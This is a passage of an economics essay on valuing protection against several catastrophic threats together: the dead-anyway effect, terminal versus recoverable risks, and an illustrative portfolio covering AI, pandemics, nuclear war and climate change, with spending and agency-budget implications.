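Health economists found the same interaction in decisions about individual lives. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argued that judging a health programme only by the disease it targets may greatly understate its effect. A child protected against measles has more to gain from protection against malaria, so her parents have more reason to pay for it. A working-paper version by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, starts from the fact that a person cannot die twice, so people don't waste resources on causes of death other than the most immediate.

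The first version of the same work, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* (1995), looks for this behaviour in data on vaccination against neonatal tetanus. If families respond to a vaccine by also doing more about other diseases, deaths fall by more than the vaccine alone would explain. Chang looked for the conditions under which spending to reduce one health risk encourages spending to reduce another, and noted that the two can become substitutes when those conditions aren't met.

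Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. A person who is likely to die will pay more for a given improvement in her chances of survival, because money is usually worth less to her if she dies. They call this the "dead-anyway" effect.

In one example, a person with wealth of 50 and a 25% chance of dying would pay 15.7 to cut that chance by 6.25 percentage points. With the same utility function but an initial risk of 50%, she would pay about 19.5 for the same cut. Similarly, a rational player of Russian roulette should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet.

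Removing a bullet from a six-chamber gun raises the chance of survival by one sixth, however many bullets remain, but removing one of two independent threats raises it by less when the other threat is large. Competing risks therefore reduce how much protection improves survival, while the dead-anyway effect reduces the welfare people lose by paying for it. Which effect is larger depends on how the risks combine and how people pay.

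Pratt and Zeckhauser also identify a "high-payment" effect that works against the dead-anyway effect. When a few people bear most of a risk, each pays a large amount to reduce it, and giving up each further dollar is harder. In one of their examples, 100 people face one expected death. If a programme cuts the risk by a tenth, the dead-anyway effect is larger, so total willingness to pay is highest when few people bear the risk. The high-payment effect is larger if the programme cuts the risk by a quarter, and total willingness to pay is then highest when everyone shares the risk.

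For ordinary public health, Pratt and Zeckhauser recommend removing the dead-anyway effect from the calculation. A dying patient's indifference to money is a poor guide to public spending, because the money comes from taxpayers, most of whom will survive and still value it. That reasoning doesn't carry over to extinction, where the taxpayers are the potential victims. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that the effect depends on missing markets for annuities and life insurance, and taxpayers couldn't insure themselves against extinction because no market could pay anyone afterward.

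### When extinction looks like an improvement

To compare the benefits of survival with its cost, an analyst needs a utility function in which survival raises welfare. The function behind the earlier formulas does not meet this requirement. With η above 1 and no added constant, utility is always negative, so ending humanity removes negative terms from the sum and appears to raise total welfare.

With Martin and Pindyck's seven threats and η = 2, welfare is −1/D = −37.8. Adding a terminal hazard of 0.2% a year without changing the utility function raises welfare to −35.2. Taken literally, this means society would give up 7% of its consumption to acquire a risk of extinction. An analyst can catch the error by adding a small terminal hazard to any model and checking that welfare falls.

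The remedy is to add a constant b to utility, as Hall and Jones do, and set utility after extinction at zero. Martin and Pindyck note that no observation determines the value of b. The constant cancels out of their own results, but it does not cancel for a threat that could end humanity, because removing such a threat changes how many years people live.

An analyst can choose b to match what people pay for safety. The earlier value of 8, at η = 2, makes a year of life initially worth 7 times annual consumption. This choice assumes that the harm of extinction equals the value of all the years of life it prevents. A higher b would suit someone who also values the survival of art, science or the species itself, and a lower b would suit someone who gives little weight to people who don't yet exist.

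### When the payments matter more

Averting one threat that could end humanity increases the gain from averting another. But paying to avert the first leaves people poorer, so paying to avert the next hurts them more.

Return to the two hazards of 0.2% a year and a discount rate of 1%. Let η be 2 and b be 8, let consumption stay constant, and let each programme take a permanent share of what is left. The value of the future is then 7/0.014 = 500 if society does nothing. Giving up a fraction w to remove one threat changes it to

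[8 − 1/(1 − w)]/0.012

which equals 500 when w is 50%. The table shows how much society would then pay, as a share of remaining consumption, to remove the second threat.

| Cost of removing the first threat | Willingness to pay to remove the second |
|---|---|
| nothing | 53.8% |
| 5% | 52.4% |
| 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 47.4% |
| 40% | 38.8% |

If the first programme costs less than 12.5% of consumption, it makes the second more worthwhile. If it costs more, it makes the second less worthwhile. For η = 2, the dividing line is

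(7/8) × h₁/(δ + h)

where h₁ is the hazard that the first programme removes and h is the total before it starts. The 7/8 comes from the value of a year of life, and a lower value would reduce it.

This formula shows when reinforcement is the stronger effect. The dividing line rises from 12.5% to 35% if the discount rate falls to 0.1%, because the risk of extinction then accounts for most of the reduction in the future's value. It falls to about 7% if the discount rate is 2%. Higher risk aversion makes payments more painful, so the line falls to about 5% at η = 4 if a year of life is still worth 7 times annual consumption. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the line at η = 2 rises from 12.5% to about 24%, because payments are less painful for richer generations.

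A programme that fails the separate test can therefore belong in the best set. Suppose removing the first threat costs 5% and removing the second costs 51%. Society would pay only 50% to remove the second while the first remains, but 52.4% once the first is gone. The rule that society should never avert a threat whose w is no greater than its τ doesn't hold for terminal threats, even when η is above 1.

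With permanent payments, however, the reversal is limited. If consumption is constant and η is above 1, a set of programmes beats doing nothing only if

1 + sum of the B's > product of the (1 + K)'s

where each B is the utility benefit of removing one terminal threat while the others remain. This is the same condition as for recoverable threats. It can't hold if every programme fails the separate test, because the costs multiply to at least as much as they would if they added. A longer future brings more years of life but also more years of payments.

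Reinforcement is much stronger for programmes that society pays for once, at the start. In the annual example, the second removal then adds 40% more years than the first, and society makes no further payments in those years. The second initial payment still reduces welfare more than the first, but this matters little if both are small. A government comparing a single research effort with permanent inspections should count each cost when it is paid, because spreading the research cost over all future years would hide part of the interaction.

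### High risk and the value of the future

Philosophers have debated a larger version of the same interaction, in which the threats are existential catastrophes. These are catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the risk of one by 2100 at one in six. He also developed a simple model of the value of reducing such a risk. David Thorstad used the model in *High risk, low reward* to question whether reducing these risks is as valuable as many people suppose.

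The model gives every century the same value v and the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of future centuries is

v(1 − r)/r

which is four centuries' worth if r is 20%, and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survival brings v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore

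fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. A higher starting risk means a larger reduction but also a shorter future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

Removing a particular threat is more like reducing total risk by a fixed number of percentage points. In the model, a one-point reduction is worth 0.01v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the total risk. Each point is therefore worth less when the other threats pose more risk. It is worth 5% of a century's value if the total risk is 20%, and 50% if it is 2%.

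One reply Thorstad considers is that later centuries may be worth more, with larger populations and better lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far away it is, then when the risk is 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century, and when the risk is 0.2%, it is worth 50 centuries. If value grows with the square of that distance, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries and about 50,000 centuries, respectively. Growth raises the value of protection, but it also makes a high background risk more damaging, because that risk makes people less likely to reach the best centuries.

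Another reply is that protection may last. An institution that removed all risk for ten centuries would be worth ten times as much as one that removed it for a single century. But if the risk is 20% per century, an action that lowered it to 18% in every future century would add only five ninths of the value of one century.

The most important reply is that the dangerous period may be short. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that new technologies make the present unusually dangerous, but that humanity will become much safer if it learns to control them. The table uses Thorstad's formula to give the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period.

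| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 0.13 | 0.39 |

If the risk stayed at 20% for ever, the same cut would be worth 0.1. The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts only one century, high risk no longer reduces the value of each percentage point cut, since the future after this century is equally long whatever the risk is now. Independent threats within the century still interact, but only modestly at a total risk of one in six.

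Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall in risk is weak. Nobody can observe risks several centuries ahead, and controlling today's technologies wouldn't prevent people from inventing new dangers. He disputes that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but accepts that it may still be valuable. With η = 2 and b = 8, giving up 1% of consumption for a century reduces that century's value by about 0.14%. If that money cut this century's risk by a tenth, the benefit would be about 70 times that loss, even if the risk otherwise stayed at 20% per century for ever. It is harder to tell whether any programme could achieve such a reduction.

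### Terminal and recoverable threats together

A society that faces both kinds of threat can still use the earlier formulas for the recoverable ones. A terminal hazard h makes each later year less likely to happen, so it works like an increase in δ. The utility benefit of averting a recoverable threat becomes

B = a/(D + h)

where a is that threat's contribution to harm and D is calculated without the terminal hazard. The constant b has no effect here, because removing the recoverable threat doesn't change how long humanity lasts.

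At η = 2, adding a 0.2% annual risk of human extinction lowers the benefit of averting Martin and Pindyck's mega-virus, B, from 0.189 to 0.176, and the willingness to pay to avert it, w, from 15.9% to 15.0%. At η = 4, w falls from 30.9% to 29.0%. Recoverable background threats raise w instead. At η = 2, the other six threats raise it from 12.5% to 15.9%, a much larger change.

The value of removing the terminal threat does depend on b. The next table uses η = 2, growth and discount rates of 2% a year, and b = 8.

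| Threat removed | Other threats present | w |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | none | 12.5% |
| Mega-virus | six recoverable | 15.9% |
| Mega-virus | six recoverable, one terminal | 15.0% |
| Terminal threat | none | 58% |
| Terminal threat | seven recoverable | 47% |
| Terminal threat | seven recoverable, another terminal | 44% |

Recoverable threats make paying for protection against extinction less worthwhile. They reduce the value of a future without extinction by only about 3%, but they make a permanent cut in consumption do 50% more harm, because people expect to be poorer.

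The values of w, the share of consumption society would pay to avert a threat, are high for the terminal threat but consistent with what people pay for safety. At the Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life (VSL), avoiding a 0.2% yearly risk of death is worth about $19,400 per person, or 47% of average American consumption. Society would also pay 47% to avert the terminal threat, but the exact match is a coincidence because the VSL calculation counts only people now alive. If a year of life were initially worth 3 times annual consumption instead of 7, society would pay 29%.

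Adding the terminal hazard doesn't change which of the seven recoverable threats society should avert, at η = 2 or η = 4. At η = 2, the hazard would have to exceed about 0.46% a year, or 37% a century, before bioterrorism was no longer worth averting. Paying to avert the terminal threat doesn't change the choice either, because the payment raises the harm from consumption losses by the same factor whichever recoverable threats society averts.

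Averting the terminal threat usually makes it more valuable to avert recoverable ones, and vice versa. Averting the terminal threat restores w for the mega-virus to 15.9%. Averting the five recoverable threats in the best set at η = 2 raises w for the terminal threat from 47% to 54%, even though society gives up 11.4% of its consumption to pay for those programmes. The programmes remove more harm than their cost adds, so people feel later payments less.

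Some threats could be recoverable or terminal, depending on their severity. Suppose a virus that kills everyone has a 0.02% chance of appearing each year, a hundredth of the chance of an ordinary mega-virus. Stopping both would be worth 23% of consumption at η = 2, compared with 15.9% for stopping mega-viruses alone. An analyst should therefore use the power law for the outcomes people would survive and value the chance of extinction separately.

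## A portfolio for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Martin and Pindyck set nuclear war aside in their 2015 calculation and did not include AI. To compare these two threats with pandemics and climate change, an analyst needs to estimate how often each catastrophe would occur, the average loss it would cause and the cost of averting it. For AI and nuclear war, almost all of these estimates rest on expert judgement.

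### How likely each catastrophe is

The most detailed recent estimates for AI come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe from each of the study's 24 AI risks above 5%.

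The study counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions. This is a low bar, since Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage. The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be added. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit at least two of them.

Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are much lower and vary widely. Saeri and colleagues cite a figure of about 3% this century from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. This must be the participating specialists' view, because the tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put extinction from all causes by 2100 at only 1%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Toby Ord estimated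 a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it would end in disaster.

Surveys of AI researchers give figures similar to Ord's. In one survey of more than 2,500 researchers, cited by Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers to an earlier survey of this kind.

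Pandemics have killed an average of about 0.03% of the world's population a year over the past century or so. That rate is a starting point for estimating the risk, but laboratory-made pathogens could be far worse than anything in the historical record. In 2025, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus implied a 7.6% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would cut the world's population by at least 10% within five years.

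Metaculus forecasters also gave an 11% chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070. Shulman and Thornley cite an average of expert and forecaster estimates that puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. Ord estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century, and Shulman and Thornley estimate about 3%. The historical record can't show which estimate is right, because even at 0.38% a year, the world had about a three in four chance of getting from 1945 to today without a nuclear war between the two countries.

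For climate change, we can use half of Martin and Pindyck's arrival rate to reflect the lower warming projections published since 2015. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, the same as for nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces both figures.

The next table converts these estimates into yearly rates.

| Event | Estimate | Rate per year |
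|---|---|---|
| AI: over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 21.5% in 5 years | 4.8% |
| AI: extinction (tournament specialists) | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| AI: existential catastrophe (Ord) | 10% in a century | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic: at least 10% of people die | 7.6% by 2100 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic: existential catastrophe (Ord) | 3% in a century | 0.03% |
| Thermonuclear war (Metaculus) | 11% by 2070 | 0.26% |
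| Full-scale nuclear war (Ord) | 5% in a century | 0.05% |
| Climate catastrophe | half the 2015 rate | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war or climate: existential catastrophe (Ord) | 0.1% each in a century | 0.001% each |

The highest rate for AI is more than a hundred times the lowest, mainly because the estimates describe different events. Combining the 4.8% rate with the damage of an extinction would give an absurd result.

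### How bad each catastrophe would be

Climate change and nuclear war mostly threaten losses from which humanity could recover, although a nuclear war could kill most people. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected deaths from famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions, and some scientists doubt that the smoke would have such severe effects.

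AI differs from the other three because many people who worry about it are mainly concerned with extinction or permanent loss of control. Its recoverable harms, such as cyberattacks on power grids and banks, are more likely but much smaller. A single average loss would hide this difference, so the calculation below treats the two kinds of AI catastrophe separately.

### What protection costs and what governments spend

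Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could take over a decade and add up their costs. Vaccines, protective equipment, laboratory safety and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater would cost about $300 billion. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war, such as arms control and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. They round the total up to $400 billion over the decade, or about 0.13% of US GDP a year.

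None of these measures would remove a threat completely. Nobody has a credible estimate of what it would cost to do that for AI or nuclear war, and the 2% for pandemics is Martin and Pindyck's guess.

Current spending is uneven and hard to compare across threats. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, puts spending on AI safety at about $50 million in 2020. It has surely grown since then, but in January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88 billion over five years for pandemics, but the amount requested may differ from the amount spent.

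Climate change receives far more. The International Energy Agency estimated world investment in clean energy, grids and efficiency at about $2.2 trillion in 2025, or nearly 2% of world output, but much of this money would have gone into energy anyway. Nuclear-armed states spend about $100 billion a year on their arsenals, which their governments believe reduce the risk of nuclear war and critics believe increase it.

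### The case for a cheap package

Shulman and Thornley argue that their package passes an ordinary cost-benefit test that places no value on distant generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85% within a decade.

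They assume the package would cut the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a US population of 330 million, this would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, compared with a cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

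These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. The ratio exceeds 20 if the calculation also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

The weak point in this argument is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many versions of the world consistent with what we know, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. No data support that judgement directly. But the package would still break even with a cut of 0.06 points, and the case for its pandemic measures doesn't depend on that judgement. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If these measures lowered the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth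 $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost.

The AI measures are easier to justify than the whole package because they cost so little. On the same cautious inputs, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

### Jones's much larger figures

Jones, who wrote the health spending study with Robert Hall, asks how much society should spend on AI risk if it cares only about people alive today. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

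Jones's model also accounts for how effective spending is. In the model, AI has a one-off 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk, and each further amount would remove less. With η = 2, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

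| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| none | 15.8% |
| risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| a year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| one future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

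These shares seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. In his baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. His equations give the published shares only if we weigh the benefit against one year of lost consumption instead of ten.

When all ten years count, the best amount in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollars spent return less than half their cost. It would also be zero in most of the simulations. The 15.8% would be right for a risk of about 10%, and a 5% risk would justify about 8% of GDP. Jones repeats in the published chapter that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, but that is true only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in his baseline.

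This doesn't undermine the case for cheap measures, because the model doesn't include any. Under its assumptions, $10 billion would remove only about one ten-thousandth of the risk. If AI safety research can produce a few inexpensive successes, the first billions will remove much more. Jones therefore disagrees with Shulman and Thornley less about the value of survival than about how much spending reduces the risk, and there is little evidence on that.

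### Four threats in one table

No published study appears to apply the joint rule to a set of threats that includes AI. Among the works citing Martin and Pindyck's article by December 2025, only a few concern AI. Jones notes that other existential risks could enter his model through the discount rate, but he leaves them out because he expects them to make little difference. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat the risk of extinction as a reason for impatience and find that a greater threat gives people less incentive to invest in avoiding it. Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner choose among programmes against different threats.

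The following calculation is only an illustration. It uses Martin and Pindyck's formulas with η = 2 and with growth and time preference at 2% a year, and it treats all four threats as recoverable.

| | λ | Average loss | β | τ | B | K | B/K | Highest hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.005 | 20% | 4 | 1% | 0.052 | 0.010 | 5.1 | 1.19 |
| Pandemics | 0.02 | 12.5% | 7 | 2% | 0.103 | 0.020 | 5.1 | 1.13 |
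| Nuclear war | 0.002 | 33% | 2 | 2% | 0.062 | 0.020 | 3.0 | 1.18 |
| Climate | 0.002 | 20% | 4 | 2% | 0.021 | 0.020 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

For AI, λ is about a tenth of the rate from the Delphi study, assuming that one in ten of those events would be large enough to matter here. The loss for pandemics is equivalent to about 2.4% of people dying. Past pandemics imply about 1.5%, and the rest allows for engineered pandemics. The rate for nuclear war lies between Ord's and Metaculus's estimates. The costs for AI and nuclear war are placeholders.

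The forecasting tournament provides a check on these inputs, because participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 9% and specialists at 20%. In the table, the four threats together have about an 18% chance of doing equivalent harm by then, which is close to the specialists' estimate and about twice the superforecasters'.

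All four threats pass the separate test, though climate change barely does. AI, pandemics and nuclear war also clear their highest hurdles, so society should avert all three, at a cost of 4.9% of consumption. Once those three are averted, climate change does not clear its hurdle of 1.22.

Modest changes to the assumptions would put climate change in the best set of threats to avert. It would belong there if removing the threat cost less than 1.7% of consumption, which is within the IPCC's range of estimates, or if the average loss were a little over 22%. It would also belong there if the calculation included Martin and Pindyck's five smaller threats, from nuclear terrorism to earthquakes, and assumed that society does not avert them. Even if climate change stays out of the set, the cheapest cuts in emissions would still be worth making.

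A society would lose about 0.3% of consumption by averting all four threats rather than the best three, and 13.5% by averting none.

The table has no results for η = 4 because the assumed severity of nuclear war makes harm infinite at that value. If society is that averse to risk, the model can't compare programmes to avert a war that might kill billions.

### Changing the AI row

The AI row is the least certain, so the next table replaces it with other versions of the threat. The first column of figures gives society's willingness to pay to remove the AI threat while the other three remain. The second gives the most society should pay to remove it, as a share of remaining consumption, after averting pandemics and nuclear war. In the extinction rows, a year of life is initially worth 7 times annual consumption, and future people count as much as present ones apart from discounting.

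| Version of the AI threat | Others remain | Pandemics and nuclear war averted |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable, once in 2,000 years | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Recoverable, once in 200 years | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Recoverable, once in 50 years | 19.6% | 16.9% |
| Extinction, 1% a century | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Extinction, one-off 1% chance now | 11% | 12% |
| Extinction, 3% by 2100 and the same rate after | 21% | 22% |
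| Extinction, 10% a century | 39% | 42% |

Protection against the other threats makes averting a recoverable AI catastrophe less worthwhile, but makes averting extinction from AI more worthwhile. Both effects are small compared with the differences between rows. Deciding whether AI could end humanity, and how likely that is, matters far more than which rule to use.

Growiec and Prettner reach similarly large figures by a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with logarithmic utility would give up at least 10% of consumption a year even when the risks are about 1%, and 70% or more to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. They report results only for logarithmic utility because at higher risk aversion the planner would either refuse to build transformative AI or give up almost everything to make it safe.

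A programme that removes the threat and costs 1% of consumption is worthwhile in every row except the first. A slowdown costing 5% is worthwhile against any of the extinction risks, but not against a recoverable catastrophe that comes once in 200 years. Cheap measures need to reduce the threat only slightly to be worthwhile. Even in the first row, spending $1 billion a year in the United States is justified if it reduces the threat by a little over 1%.

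### Pausing AI and slowing it down

Slowing AI could also reduce economic growth. When the threat is recoverable, the separate test is exact for costs to the growth rate. If AI would add one percentage point to yearly growth, delaying it by five years would leave consumption about 5% lower than otherwise for ever, but growing at the same rate afterwards. A pause therefore costs a share of consumption, so the hurdle applies to it. Only a restriction that slowed growth permanently would count as a cost to the growth rate.

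Society should give up at most 0.17 percentage points of annual growth to avert a recoverable AI catastrophe that comes once in 200 years, whatever it does about the other threats. If AI would add a full percentage point to annual growth, a permanent restriction on AI would have to be very light to be worthwhile.

This independence doesn't hold for extinction risks. To avert an extinction risk of 10% a century, society should give up 1.3 points of growth a year while the other threats remain, and about 1.7 points once it has averted pandemics and nuclear war. Society therefore has to consider these decisions together even when the cost is slower growth.

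*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. According to the summary in his later paper, society should accept fairly large risks if AI also lowers death rates, because people then gain years of life as well as consumption. A later extension of the model by another writer, also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for growth from other sources. Such growth weakens the case for taking the risk, since people would become richer anyway.

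### AI as a cause and a remedy

AI may make other catastrophes more frequent, for example by helping people design pathogens or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. If so, a measure that made AI safer would reduce several threats at once. If a programme removed the AI threat in the four-threat table and also prevented 10% of pandemics and 5% of nuclear wars, its B would rise from 0.052 to 0.065.

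An analyst has to avoid counting the same event twice. Forecasts of engineered pandemics already allow for some help from AI, and many estimates of AI risk also include AI-assisted pandemics. A joint table should list each AI-assisted pandemic in only one row and record which measures would prevent it.

AI may also help to prevent catastrophes, for instance by speeding up vaccine design or finding cheaper ways to store energy. Suppose a slowdown in AI removed the AI threat but delayed new medical tools, making pandemics 50% more frequent. In the four-threat table, that slowdown would bring no net benefit even if it were free. Restrictions on dangerous uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would avoid most of the loss from delayed medical tools.

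The same consideration affects timing. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could be safer if it makes humanity rich enough to spend more on safety and so shortens the time of perils. That argument fails if the growth comes from the technology that creates the risk and safety work can't keep up.

### When the interdependence matters

For measures that cost a small fraction of GDP, the two rules rarely lead to different decisions. No hurdle in the four-threat table exceeds 1.22, and even with cautious inputs Shulman and Thornley's package has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. A package that cut all four threats by 5% would raise the hurdle for the next programme by only about 0.01.

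Higher risk aversion makes the hurdle harder to clear. At η = 4, the hurdle in the seven-threat example reached about 4.8. The cautious ratio of 1.6 would fall well short of that, but the ratio of more than 5 that Shulman and Thornley think more likely would just clear it.

The interdependence matters most for programmes that cost several per cent of consumption and whose benefits are not much larger. Completely removing the climate threat is one example in the table. Another is slowing AI to guard against a recoverable catastrophe that occurs once in 200 years. If the slowdown costs between 4.2% and 4.9% of consumption, it passes when tested separately but should not go ahead alongside programmes against pandemics and nuclear war.

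### Separate agencies and fixed budgets

In most governments, different ministries handle health, defence, energy and technology. Špačková and Straub (2015), in *Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints*, studied a similar problem in flood protection, where towns plan their own defences but draw on one budget. If the budget is unlimited, each town can choose its best plan alone, but only if the projects are marginal. If the budget is capped, money spent in one town is unavailable in another, and separate plans no longer add up to the best overall plan.

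Their solution is for the central authority to set one minimum reduction in expected damage per extra euro for all towns. Each town adds protection until a further euro would achieve less than that minimum. Ranking projects by their overall benefit-cost ratios can give a worse result, partly because some countries and agencies measure benefits against existing protection and others against no protection.

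The hurdle could serve as such a standard for catastrophes. A finance ministry could estimate it from all the programmes under consideration, tell each agency to propose only measures that clear it, and revise it when the proposals come in. If the government also capped total spending, the standard would have to be higher.

Dividing the money equally can do more damage than the separate test. Suppose the government in the four-threat example gives each of four agencies 1% of consumption, and spending 1% halves any threat that costs 2% to remove. Society would then remove the AI threat and halve the other three. Spending the same total to remove the AI and pandemic threats and halve the threat of nuclear war would be better by about 3.5% of consumption, ten times the loss from wrongly adding the climate programme.

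### Countries and companies that leave the cost to others

Protection against a global threat benefits every country, but a government usually counts only the benefit to its own people. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's consumption and would have to pay for the whole world's programmes. Removing AI risk would take 4% of its consumption, and removing the risk of pandemics or nuclear war would take 8% each. Given the benefits in the four-threat table, it should pay to remove the risks from AI and pandemics, but not from nuclear war. A country with a tenth of the world's consumption should pay for none of the three programmes, even though the world as a whole should pay for all of them.

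Shulman and Thornley give a similar example. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, on their cautious inputs, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

AI companies face the same problem. In his interview with Gilson, Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. He suggests taxing the specialised chips used to train AI systems and spending the revenue on safety research. He also suggests international controls like those on nuclear weapons. A chip tax would raise money and slow development, so a joint review would have to record its effect on growth as well as its revenue.

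### What a joint review would ask for

A government that wanted to choose among these programmes together would need the same information from every agency:

- the yearly chance and the range of losses for each threat, with extinction reported separately
- the other threats assumed to remain, and common values for growth, discounting and risk aversion
- how much each measure would reduce or increase every threat on the list, including threats that belong to another agency
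- the cost beyond existing spending, who pays it and when, and whether it lowers consumption once or slows its growth
- at least one smaller and one larger version of each programme

Agencies already produce parts of the first and fourth items. The third is the hardest to supply, because health officials must estimate the effects of AI policy and AI officials must estimate the effects on disease. It is also the most likely to change the choice about AI, since the same restriction on AI could prevent an engineered pandemic or delay the vaccine against one.
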